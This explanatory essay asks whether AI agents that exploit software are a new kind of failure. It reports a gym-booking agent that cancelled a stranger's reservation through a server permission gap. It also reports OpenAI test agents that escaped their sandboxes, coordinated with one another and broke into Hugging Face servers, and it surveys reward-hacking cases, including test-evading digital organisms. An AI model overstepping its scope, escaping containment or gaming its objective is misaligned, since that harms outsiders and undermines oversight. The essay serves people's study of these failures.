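# Are AI agents that exploit software to finish a task a new kind of failure?

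## Two incidents and the question they raised

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by operating other software. It opens web pages, runs commands, fills in forms and sends messages, often through many steps with nobody watching. Most agents that people use in 2026 are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During 2026 several such agents broke into outsiders' computer systems, although nobody had asked them to. Engineers, AI researchers and officials have since disagreed about how to describe this. Some see a new kind of safety failure. Others see behaviour that computer scientists described long before language models existed, or blame insecure software and careless testing. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discusses two cases that illustrate the disagreement, a gym booking in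 Melbourne and an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### A gym class in Melbourne

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked his AI agent to get him into a Pilates class that was often full. He used OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own machines and can message through WhatsApp, and had connected it to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. These details come from SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report. Bird had already let the agent manage his email and calendar and book restaurants.

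Within minutes the agent reported that it could book him into classes much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and before replying it cancelled the one held by the first person on the list. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", it wrote, "and it actually went through". This moved Bird up to third, still without a place in the class.

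Bird asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. The other member would have to rejoin at the back of the list, behind him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent apologised and wrote that it "should have been more careful". Bird then had it draft an email about the flaw to the supplier of the booking software, and he approved the text before it went out, according to the Australian edition of Men's Fitness. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," he wrote on his blog. The agent had called the cancellation a test, but it ran the test on a live booking system, so a real person lost their place in the queue.

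All of this is Bird's own account, which he gave to ABC News, the Australian public broadcaster. ABC News published it on 10 August, four months after the event. Bird has deleted his blog post from the time without explaining why, and he declined the BBC's request for an interview. The gym and the software supplier have not been named. The supplier told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond to the broadcaster. According to Fox News, Bird is head of AI at Affinda, an Australian software firm. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes the most popular comment in a Reddit thread on the case, whose writer took his claims "with a huge grain of salt" because Bird sells AI to businesses. The day after the ABC News report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, issued a notice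 (ASD, 2026) that relied on the report and added no findings of its own.

The retellings also disagree with one another. Some put the early bookings several weeks beyond the limit and others put them months beyond it; The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* gives both. Tom's Hardware says the agent only offered these bookings, while most other outlets say it made them. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* puts Bird first on the list, which the agent's own message contradicts. The model is also a little uncertain. The BBC names Opus 4.6, but Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the original report did not specify one.

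The story is easy to believe because weak permission checks are an old and common fault in web software. But it comes from a single witness with a professional interest in the subject, and the gym has not confirmed it. It is useful as an illustration, but it cannot show how often agents do such things, and no argument about them should depend on it alone.

### How an agent acts, and how a rule goes unenforced

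A large language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, somebody has to wrap an ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness. In Bird's case, the harness was OpenClaw and the model was Claude. Other combinations are possible. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes choosing Claude as the program's "brain" during set-up, when ChatGPT was also an option.

The model and harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools it may use, such as a browser, a command line or an account that the user has logged in to. The model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as fetching a page or sending a request. The harness carries this out and returns the result to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the model writes a final message for the user. The whole arrangement is called an "LLM agent".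 A person approves a step only if whoever set up the harness made it pause for approval. ASD recommends such pauses, particularly where an agent may deal with outside services or other people.

The model proposes actions and the harness executes them, so people who agree that the gym agent went wrong can still disagree about which part was at fault. Steinberger told Information Age that the episode could happen "with any harness" and that the latest models from the leading companies would usually refuse, which implies that the fault was in the model. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told the same magazine that OpenClaw gives a model tools and web access "without strong guardrails", which points to the harness. A refusal by the model, a block in the harness or a better booking system would have saved the stranger's place.

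Booking systems of this kind have two layers: a page in the browser that displays classes and buttons, and a server, the computer that stores the bookings and changes them when it receives a request. Requests reach the server through an application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of messages such as "book" and "cancel" that any program can send in the right format. Suppose the gym doesn't want members to book more than a week ahead, so the page leaves out the button for later classes. Members can't book those classes through the page. But if the server doesn't also check the date, a program can book them by sending the "book" message directly to the server, even though this breaks the gym's rule.

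IBTimes UK reports that the website of Bird's gym showed limits that the underlying system did not enforce. There was also a second, narrower gap. Men's Fitness reports that the software checked permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled.

Security engineers call such a gap a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner did not mean to allow. To exploit a vulnerability is to use it. A server may accept a request that nobody authorised. The scope of a task is the set of systems and actions that the people in charge have authorised for it, explicitly or implicitly. Bird spelled out very little of the scope. He wanted a class and asked whether he could move up a list. A human assistant would have assumed that other people's bookings were off limits.

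It is less clear whether the early bookings were outside the agent's scope. Bird asked the agent his second question after learning that it had found a way past the booking window, and press accounts describe him as alarmed only by the cancellation. He could not have authorized the cancellation, however, because the reservation belonged to another member.

A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. They set it a task, let it make many attempts, and have a program or another model give each attempt a score, called the reward. Over many rounds, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely and whatever it did in low-scoring ones less likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down how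 to do the task. But the procedure uses only the score, so it reinforces a trick that the scorer fails to catch just as it would a sound solution.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a collection of 898 tasks that appeared on 11 May, according to a chronology by the software developer Simon Willison. In each task an agent has to exploit a given piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called the "flag". OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of the tasks correctly, and some may have no known solution. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Unlike Bird's agent, these agents were assigned to break into software, but the assignment covered only the targets supplied by the test.

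OpenAI wanted to know the most that the models could do, so it removed some of the usual protections. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without its production classifiers, the separate programs that stop its public models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. The models also refused fewer requests for such activity than the public versions do. For safety, the company relied on isolation. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are closed-off virtual computers, with no direct access to the internet. Their one permitted connection was to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents on different tasks were not supposed to have any contact with one another.

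The isolation had begun to fail two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the first note that an agent left for other agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May, both during training. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. The people who dealt with a security incident on the package service on 5 July did not understand its significance. They closed the gaps they knew of and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents were online again and exchanging messages. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet, and from 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for ExploitGym solutions. They reached dozens of machines and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data.

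METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that investigated the agents' conduct independently, found around 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, with 70,000 messages in a week, and around 700 agents involved in the attack (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). According to OpenAI, the intrusion did not improve the test score.

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement and then announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. In its notice, which Willison quotes, Hugging Face blamed an "agentic security-research harness" running an unknown model. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alert to the break-in the next day, told Hugging Face, and went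 public on 21 July. When the fuller report came out in August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signs that OpenAI had missed or not acted on.

This record is much more reliable than Bird's, although most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which had a lot to explain. Anthropic and Meta had announced comparable incidents in their own testing, and Andrew Kay of the security firm Illumio told Information Age that the announcements had worked as "highly effective hype marketing". He may be right about their effect, but marketing cannot explain why Hugging Face reported a crime before it had heard from OpenAI.

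### New failure or old

Scientific American quoted both companies on the attack. Hugging Face wrote that it matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", while OpenAI called it "unprecedented". Both can be true, since a forecast is usually about something that has not happened yet. Schneier (2026) similarly notes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had long used examples like the gym case as hypotheticals in his talks. Neither these predictions nor the lack of an earlier recorded case shows whether this is a new kind of failure.

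Those who call the failure new can argue that earlier programs cheated only within the game or test they were given, and affected only the score. An LLM agent given an everyday task can search for security flaws in systems across the internet, work out how to exploit them, and harm people who have never dealt with its user or its maker. It has also been trained on human writing, which is full of information about what people permit and forbid, and some of the OpenAI agents wrote that their attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. On this view, a system that can state a limit and then cross it fails differently from one that never considered the limit, and wording the task more carefully will not fix the problem. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

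The opposing answer is that the agents did what goal-seeking programs have always done. When someone sets an objective that leaves out part of what they care about, the program exploits the omission. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that it was in essence "no different from a chess program beating me at chess". ASD classes the gym case as specification gaming, the established term for meeting the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. OpenAI itself traces the main cause of the July attack to a form of cheating that researchers were already documenting a decade ago. On this view, poor engineering by people turned a familiar fault into a break-in: a booking server let anyone cancel anyone else's booking, a sealed test environment had a way out, and nobody followed up on warnings. Shafiabady said that the AI had not created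 the gym's flaw but "simply found it faster than a human ever would". If that is right, more capable agents make old engineering mistakes more harmful, and the remedy is to avoid those mistakes.

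## What would make a failure a new kind

The gym case already appears in two public records under different headings. ASD filed it under specification gaming, which describes how the agent went about its task. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents includes an entry titled OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), which is AI-generated and does not speak for the organisation. The entry classifies the event by harm, because someone gained unfair access to classes and other members could lose their places. Both headings are reasonable, but an event that fits a known category in one scheme may fit none in another, so whether a failure is new depends on how failures are sorted.

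### The chain from fault to failure

Engineers who build systems that people rely on, such as air traffic control, have worked for decades on how to classify failures. The vocabulary in Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues' *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) has lasted well. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2015) judged it still useful in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, though he also pointed to a rival set of terms in an international standard.

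In this scheme, a failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is what investigators judge or suppose to be the cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never become visible outside the system.

In the gym case, the missing permission check was a dormant fault in the booking server, and the agent's "cancel" message activated it. The resulting error was that the stored waiting list no longer included a member who was entitled to be on it. The failure came when the gym's system used that list as if it were correct.

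But the chain starts before the server. One system's failure can reach the next system as a fault from outside. The agent was a system delivering a service to Bird, and its failure reached the server as a cancellation. Further back, something in the model's training, the harness or the request led the model to propose that cancellation. Avižienis and colleagues add that an outside fault can harm a system only if that system already has a vulnerability. So people who blame the agent and people who blame the server can both be right, because they are pointing at different links in the same chain.

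They also separate a system's specification, the description of what it should do, from its function, what people actually intend it to do, and they measure failure against the function. A system can comply with its whole specification and still fail, because whoever wrote the specification described the function badly. People often notice this only from the consequences, so they may disagree about whether a failure has occurred. Bird's specification was a couple of chat messages. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* raises the question of whether he should have asked for a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". That condition was part of the function even though the specification left it out.

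The 2004 scheme sorts faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault arose in development or in use, inside or outside the system, and with or without malice. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 256 combinations, and its authors thought 31 of them likely. The scheme classes the use of an exploit as a human-made, malicious fault. The gym cancellation doesn't fit that class well, because no human chose it and nothing in Bird's account suggests malice. It is closer to the class for operators who deliberately break a procedure without realising what damage may follow, but that class also involves a human.

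The authors expected further combinations to appear, so a failure that fits the scheme awkwardly does not overturn it. They complained of "purportedly 'new' concepts" for threats that engineers already knew. They also expected some surprises, perhaps like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as systems became too complex for people to understand.

### Five tests and four culprits

Two failures can be alike in at least five ways. They may have the same cause, which is whatever an investigator would put at the start of the chain of events, such as a decision, a badly chosen score, or a tendency that training instilled. They may involve the same conduct, meaning the actions a log would record, whatever the reasons for them. They may be alike in whether the system represents the rule it breaks, meaning that something in its internal state stands for "this is not allowed" when it acts,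 whether or not that affects the action. They may have the same reach, which is how many systems and people the same behaviour could harm without anyone having to prepare it again. And they may have the same remedy, which is the change that stops the failure from happening again.

The same gym member could lose the same place in four ways. In the first, a programmer writes a short script that cancels the booking at the head of the list. The second involves a reinforcement learner, a program with no language and no knowledge of gyms. It can send any message that the booking API accepts, and it scores a point whenever its user moves up the queue. It starts by sending messages at random, and after enough attempts it settles on cancellations because those earned points. The third involves Bird's LLM agent, assuming his account is accurate. In the fourth, a human assistant with the same login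 as the agent notices the gap in the booking system and uses it to please an employer.

The table compares them. "Open" marks a cell that nobody can fill in without evidence.

| Test | Script | Reinforcement learner | LLM agent | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The author's decision | A score that ignores other members | Open: training, request and harness are all candidates | The assistant's decision |
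| Conduct | Cancels a stranger's booking | The same, after many random attempts | The same, after finding that the server does not check | The same, after noticing the gap |
| Represents the rule | No, though the author may know it | No | Open | Yes, in nearly every case |
| Reach | Sites that run this booking software | The software it practised on | Any service it can operate; how often it would do this is open | Any service, at one person's pace |
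| Remedy, apart from repairing the server | Delete the line; deal with the author | Change the score and retrain | Open: clearer instructions, approval steps and different training are candidates | Instruction, supervision, dismissal |

The conduct in the four cases is nearly identical, because in each the server receives a valid message and deletes a booking. The server could also stop all four with a single check that whoever cancels a booking is entitled to do so. ASD asks software makers to take this sort of precaution. Anyone who sorts failures by conduct, or by the flaw in the server, should call the gym case an old kind of failure.

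The row on rules divides the cases differently. Neither the script nor the learner has any representation of a prohibition. If the server had refused the learner's cancellations, the learner would have found only that those messages earn no points, not that they are forbidden. The human assistant knows the rule, and that knowledge can matter legally. According to IBTimes UK, the three Australian computer offences that cover this kind of conduct all require proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. The LLM agent could belong with the learner or with the human. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their attack was probably unauthorised, but we would need further evidence to tell whether such text reflects anything that guides what a model does.

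The agent's reach combines features that the other three have separately. Like a human, it can take on an unfamiliar website without being rewritten or retrained, and like a script, it can be run in as many copies as people want. According to Axios, billions of agents could soon be acting on people's behalf. Copies of one model would also share its tendencies. Avižienis and colleagues point out that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, and call the resulting failures "common-mode". A thousand copies of one agent may therefore all make the same mistake, unlike a thousand careless human assistants, whose mistakes will vary.

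Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, makes a similar point about the July attack. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, he told Scientific American that companies had run such tests for years, but models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. This is a good reason to call the agent's failure new in its reach, but not in its cause.

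### Taking away the words "new" and "rogue"

Perhaps each side has picked a different row of the table, and the rest of the dispute is about words. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to check in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), where he calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it. Once people see the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

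Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original question. If no such sentence exists, the dispute was almost certainly verbal. When a word has rival definitions, the parties can give each definition its own label and ask about them one at a time.

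People arguing about the Hugging Face incident use "rogue" in at least three senses. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, warned in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that the word risks assigning motivations without support. The economist Samuel Hammond reserves it for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Most of the quarrel is about what the word means, since Hobbhahn does not claim that the agents had malicious goals and Buckley does not claim that OpenAI intended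 the break-in.

*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that this diagnosis carries a heavy burden of proof when applied to a philosophical debate, because philosophers tend to word their claims carefully. Remarks to reporters about a breaking story are worded more loosely, and some of the speakers here explained which meaning they had in mind.

Even a verbal dispute can matter if the word changes how people react. Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples. In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom accepts almost everything Buckley says about the facts but still finds "didn't go rogue" deeply misleading, because readers will think it means they need not worry. He compares the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by relentlessly pursuing the goal its makers gave it. That AI has not "gone rogue" in Buckley's sense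 either. Haggstrom's objection is sound, but it concerns what people will infer from the phrase and does not change the facts of the July attack.

Whether the attack is new is a separate question from whether the AI went rogue. Alexander describes the attack as a misaligned AI going rogue and, in the same post, says that nothing about it is conceptually new. Buckley told the Science Media Centre, for its *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, that it "feels different", but that the model did not go rogue "in the sci-fi sense". Their comparisons can both be accurate, because Alexander compares the attack with years of AI systems cheating on tests, while Buckley compares it with people using AI to attack faster and on a larger scale, and is struck that the model treated the internet as one more obstacle.

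Chalmers suggests asking what role a word should play before asking what it applies to. Calling a failure "new" is useful as a warning that experience with earlier failures will not carry over, so old repairs may not work and old estimates of risk may be wrong. The most important test is therefore whether the failure needs a different remedy. Its cause and whether the agent knew the rule matter because they help predict which remedies will work, and its reach matters because it determines how much harm follows when they don't. Similar conduct counts for little, because failures that look alike can need different remedies, just as a cough needs different treatment when it comes from tuberculosis than when it comes from a cold.

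Several factual disagreements remain without both words, including one about scope. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it". Hobbhahn replied that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do it. Settling this would require knowing what OpenAI's instructions said and what OpenAI assumed without stating.

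The cause of the failure also matters. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, denies that these systems invent their own agendas and calls the output of language models "unpredictable and non-normative". Alexander thinks that training has given the agents goals based on succeeding at tasks. If the agents are merely unpredictable, their departures from what people want should vary widely, and many should be useless for the task. If training has taught them to pursue success, the departures should mostly be ways of finishing the task, across many kinds of task. The July attack looks more like the second pattern, since some 700 agents took part in a hunt for test answers. But the agents were exchanging messages, so they can't be counted as 700 independent trials.

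It is also unclear whether an agent represents a limit while crossing it, and whether making the limit more prominent would change what the agent does. If greater prominence would change its behavior, better instructions are a serious remedy, but they are a weak one if the agent registers the limit and crosses it anyway.

The last disagreement is about how much ordinary engineering can achieve. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that the real issue in July was OpenAI's sloppiness, and Saxe likewise thinks the company should have cut its test environment off from the outside world. That would have protected Hugging Face but not the gym, because an agent that books classes has to connect to other people's systems. Protecting the gym would require somebody to find and fix the flaws in those systems before the agents find them.

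## Specification gaming, the older failure

People who call the 2026 incidents an old kind of failure only need to identify an earlier mechanism that would lead programs to break into a company once they had the skill and the access. They propose specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but not the purpose. ASD puts the gym case under this heading. The idea is much older than the name. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, had already collected around 60 examples.

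### The purpose put into the machine

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gave an early and unusually complete version of the warning. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He began with checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener thought this disproved the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them. A machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee and act on them faster than its makers can understand them.

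He then imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody would buy. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

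His warning combines an incomplete purpose with the lack of any chance to intervene. On Bird's account the gym case had both.

Fifteen years later, the management scholar Steven Kerr described the same gap among people in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples was the university, which hopes professors will teach well but rewards them mainly for publishing. Professors know what the university hopes for, and many follow the reward anyway. So an agent can fail in this way without being ignorant or literal-minded. That weakens one argument that the failure is new, because people have long fallen short of standards they could recite, even if this behaviour is new in software.

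Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that the folly is often deliberate. Organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals, and they may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other.

AI developers also reward things they don't ultimately want, for a more technical reason. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of NetHack, a computer game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program that is still learning almost never manages this, so if researchers rewarded nothing else, it would have nothing to learn from. They usually reward the game's running score instead, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many of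 the high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over. Engineers call such a measurable stand-in a proxy, and they often need one even when they know it is imperfect.

### A boat, a brick and a radio

The best-known machine case comes from OpenAI, where researchers trained a program in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a video game about racing boats. They wanted the boat to finish the course ahead of its rivals, but they rewarded the program for the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route. They assumed that a boat with a high score would also be racing well.

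The program found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered in a circle that hit each of them just as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored about 20 per cent more, on average, than human players did. The program was trained only to score points, and circling earned more of them than finishing the race. Nobody could have found the problem by reading the scoring rule alone. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle on a track with no lagoon or with the targets laid out differently.

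The omission is easier to see in the Lego case. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red brick on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick sits on top of another. Picking up a brick and placing it accurately is difficult, and the arm instead turned the red brick upside down where it lay, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Each condition is easy to overlook until somebody has seen the arm fail.

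A third case used not reinforcement learning but an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate designs, scores them, keeps the best and makes altered copies of those, round after round. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used one to design a circuit on a physical board. They wanted an oscillator, which produces a steady rhythmic signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. They withheld capacitors, the parts an engineer would normally use to set the rhythm. The score rewarded any measurable output, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness.

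One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when the researchers connected an oscilloscope, they saw a signal whose frequency jumped about. The algorithm had produced a radio receiver. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby laboratory computers, which the researchers had not thought of as part of the experiment. The circuit amplified these signals, which were steady enough to score well over the two milliseconds that the scoring procedure sampled.

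The radio and a later case both complicate the claim that earlier programs cheated only inside the game or test they were given. In the later case, DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a program to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor. The program kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed the physicists, but it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the DeepMind team not to do this again because they feared the reactor would eventually break. No outsider was harmed in either case, but both programs used parts of the physical world that their designers had not considered.

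Older systems could also behave in ways that look deceptive. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues were studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random changes. They wanted to prevent changes that made an organism copy itself faster, so they tested each mutant in an isolated environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs typical of the test and to start again outside it. This looks like deception, but the programs could not have understood that they were being tested. Evasive behaviour in a newer system is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that something new is going on inside it.

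### When a proxy can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the structure of these cases mathematically. Reward hacking is specification gaming that exploits the score used to train or grade the system, although some researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

The definition compares policies. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and its value, written J, is the total reward that someone following it can expect to collect. Every policy has one value under the proxy and another under the true objective. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

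J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

This means that changing from π to π′ raises the score but makes the outcome worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the score can never make the outcome worse.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the consequence. A gym member is fourth on a waiting list, and an agent can move her up in three ways. The proxy is the number of places she gains. The last column shows how much she would value each method if she knew exactly what it involved.

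| Method | Places gained | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person in third place to swap | 1 | 2 |
| Ask the gym to check who still wants the class; two people drop out | 2 | 3 |
| Cancel all three bookings ahead of her | 3 | −10 |

An agent that maximises places gained will cancel the bookings, while one that maximises her endorsement will ask the gym to check the list. Switching from asking the gym to cancelling the bookings raises the proxy, places gained, from 2 to 3 but lowers the true value, her endorsement, from 3 to −10, so the proxy is hackable.

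But the result depends on which methods are available. If the server refuses to cancel other people's bookings, only the first two methods are left. The two columns rank them in the same order, so choosing between them by places gained does no harm. Restoring the gap in the server makes the proxy hackable again, even though the score hasn't changed. An agent too weak to find the gap would also look well behaved until a more capable one replaced it. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a similar pattern, in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing.

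The designer could instead repair the proxy, for example by subtracting 5 points for each booking cancelled without its owner's consent. Cancelling three bookings would then score 3 − 15 = −12, and the proxy would again rank the three methods as the user does. This repair works only if the designer has already thought of cancellations. If the agent instead falsely told the three people that the class would not run, and they all withdrew, it would score 3 points with no penalty.

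Skalse and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy that distinguishes between policies is hackable unless it ranks them exactly as the true objective does. Even the two harmless methods show this if the agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0 in both columns. Always asking for a swap gains 1 place and is worth 2 to the user. Asking the gym to check the list 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise doing nothing, scores higher, with an average gain of 1.2 places, but is worth only 1.8 to the user.

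A loss of 0.2 is too small to worry about, yet the definition treats it the same as the fall to −10. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some threshold. They add that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since a system in training may never come across the harmful policy. Even with those limits, the theorem solidly supports the case for continuity, because almost any proxy for what people want leaves room for this failure, whatever kind of system maximises it. The amount of harm depends on which policies the system can find and carry out.

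### Other people's software

In most of the classic cases, the researchers could fix the problem quickly because they controlled the whole set-up. Dharna and colleagues sort the cases into two overlapping groups, partly by whether someone has to rewrite a flawed score or close a gap in the environment when the score is reasonable. In one experiment with the video game StarCraft II, researchers wanted a team of programs to learn to fight. The programs learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's own, fairly competent software then fought for them. The researchers changed what happened at the boundary.

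Under this classification, the gym case belongs with StarCraft because the agent used a gap in its surroundings. Unlike in the StarCraft case, neither Bird nor Anthropic could close the gap, because the software belonged to a supplier that probably didn't know of either of them.

In DeepMind's 2020 essay, Krakovna and colleagues had already considered this possibility. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulator, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They argue that such failures matter outside simulators too, because the bug is secondary and the underlying fault is a false assumption that the designer built into the task. For example, they imagine a traffic-optimising system whose designers assumed that the software routing the traffic contains no bugs or security vulnerabilities "that a sufficiently clever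 agent could discover". The designers may have made this assumption without realising it, probably because the possibility of such flaws never occurred to them.

That closely resembles what happened at the gym six years later. The essay also anticipated that the problem would grow, because a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one misses, so even a small error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve. People who see the 2026 incidents as an old failure in more capable systems can cite the essay, which predicted greater severity without assuming a new kind of failure. Its example was a thought experiment, though, and the traffic system in it still had a defined objective to optimise.

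*Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, traces the behaviour back further still. They published it in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and before the gym story broke. In their view, OpenAI's model took its goal of a high test score literally. They call this behaviour "really very old", because it is how genies behave. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved. The sorcerer's apprentice told a broom to fill the cistern, and it flooded the house. An AI agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. The trouble lies in the gap between what people say and what they mean, which the essay proposes measuring with a "Genie coefficient".

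Wiener had used some of the same stories. He added W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. The comparison has lasted because the fault lies between two parties, and neither needs to be wicked. Schneier and Raghavan conclude from this that screening out bad instructions can't protect against such behaviour, because the instructions were fine.

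But the genie of folklore is literal-minded, and the gym agent probably wasn't. Bird asked whether it was possible to move him to the top of the list. A literal-minded agent would have answered yes or no. This one acted on the question, and moved him up one place rather than to the top. Schneier and Raghavan also cite a warning from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, that its latest model may show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions for the user. A genie, by contrast, waits for a wish and keeps strictly to its wording. The comparison therefore covers two different faults, sticking too closely to what someone said and going well beyond it. In both, the listener fails to supply limits that a considerate person would have taken for granted.

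### A sentence in place of a score

The boat learned to circle its lagoon because circling earned it points over a great many attempts. Bird's agent had only a message in English. As far as anyone knows, it had never practised on that gym's software, and nobody was awarding it points for places in the queue. Maximising a score therefore fully explains the boat's behaviour, but it can't explain what the agent did that afternoon.

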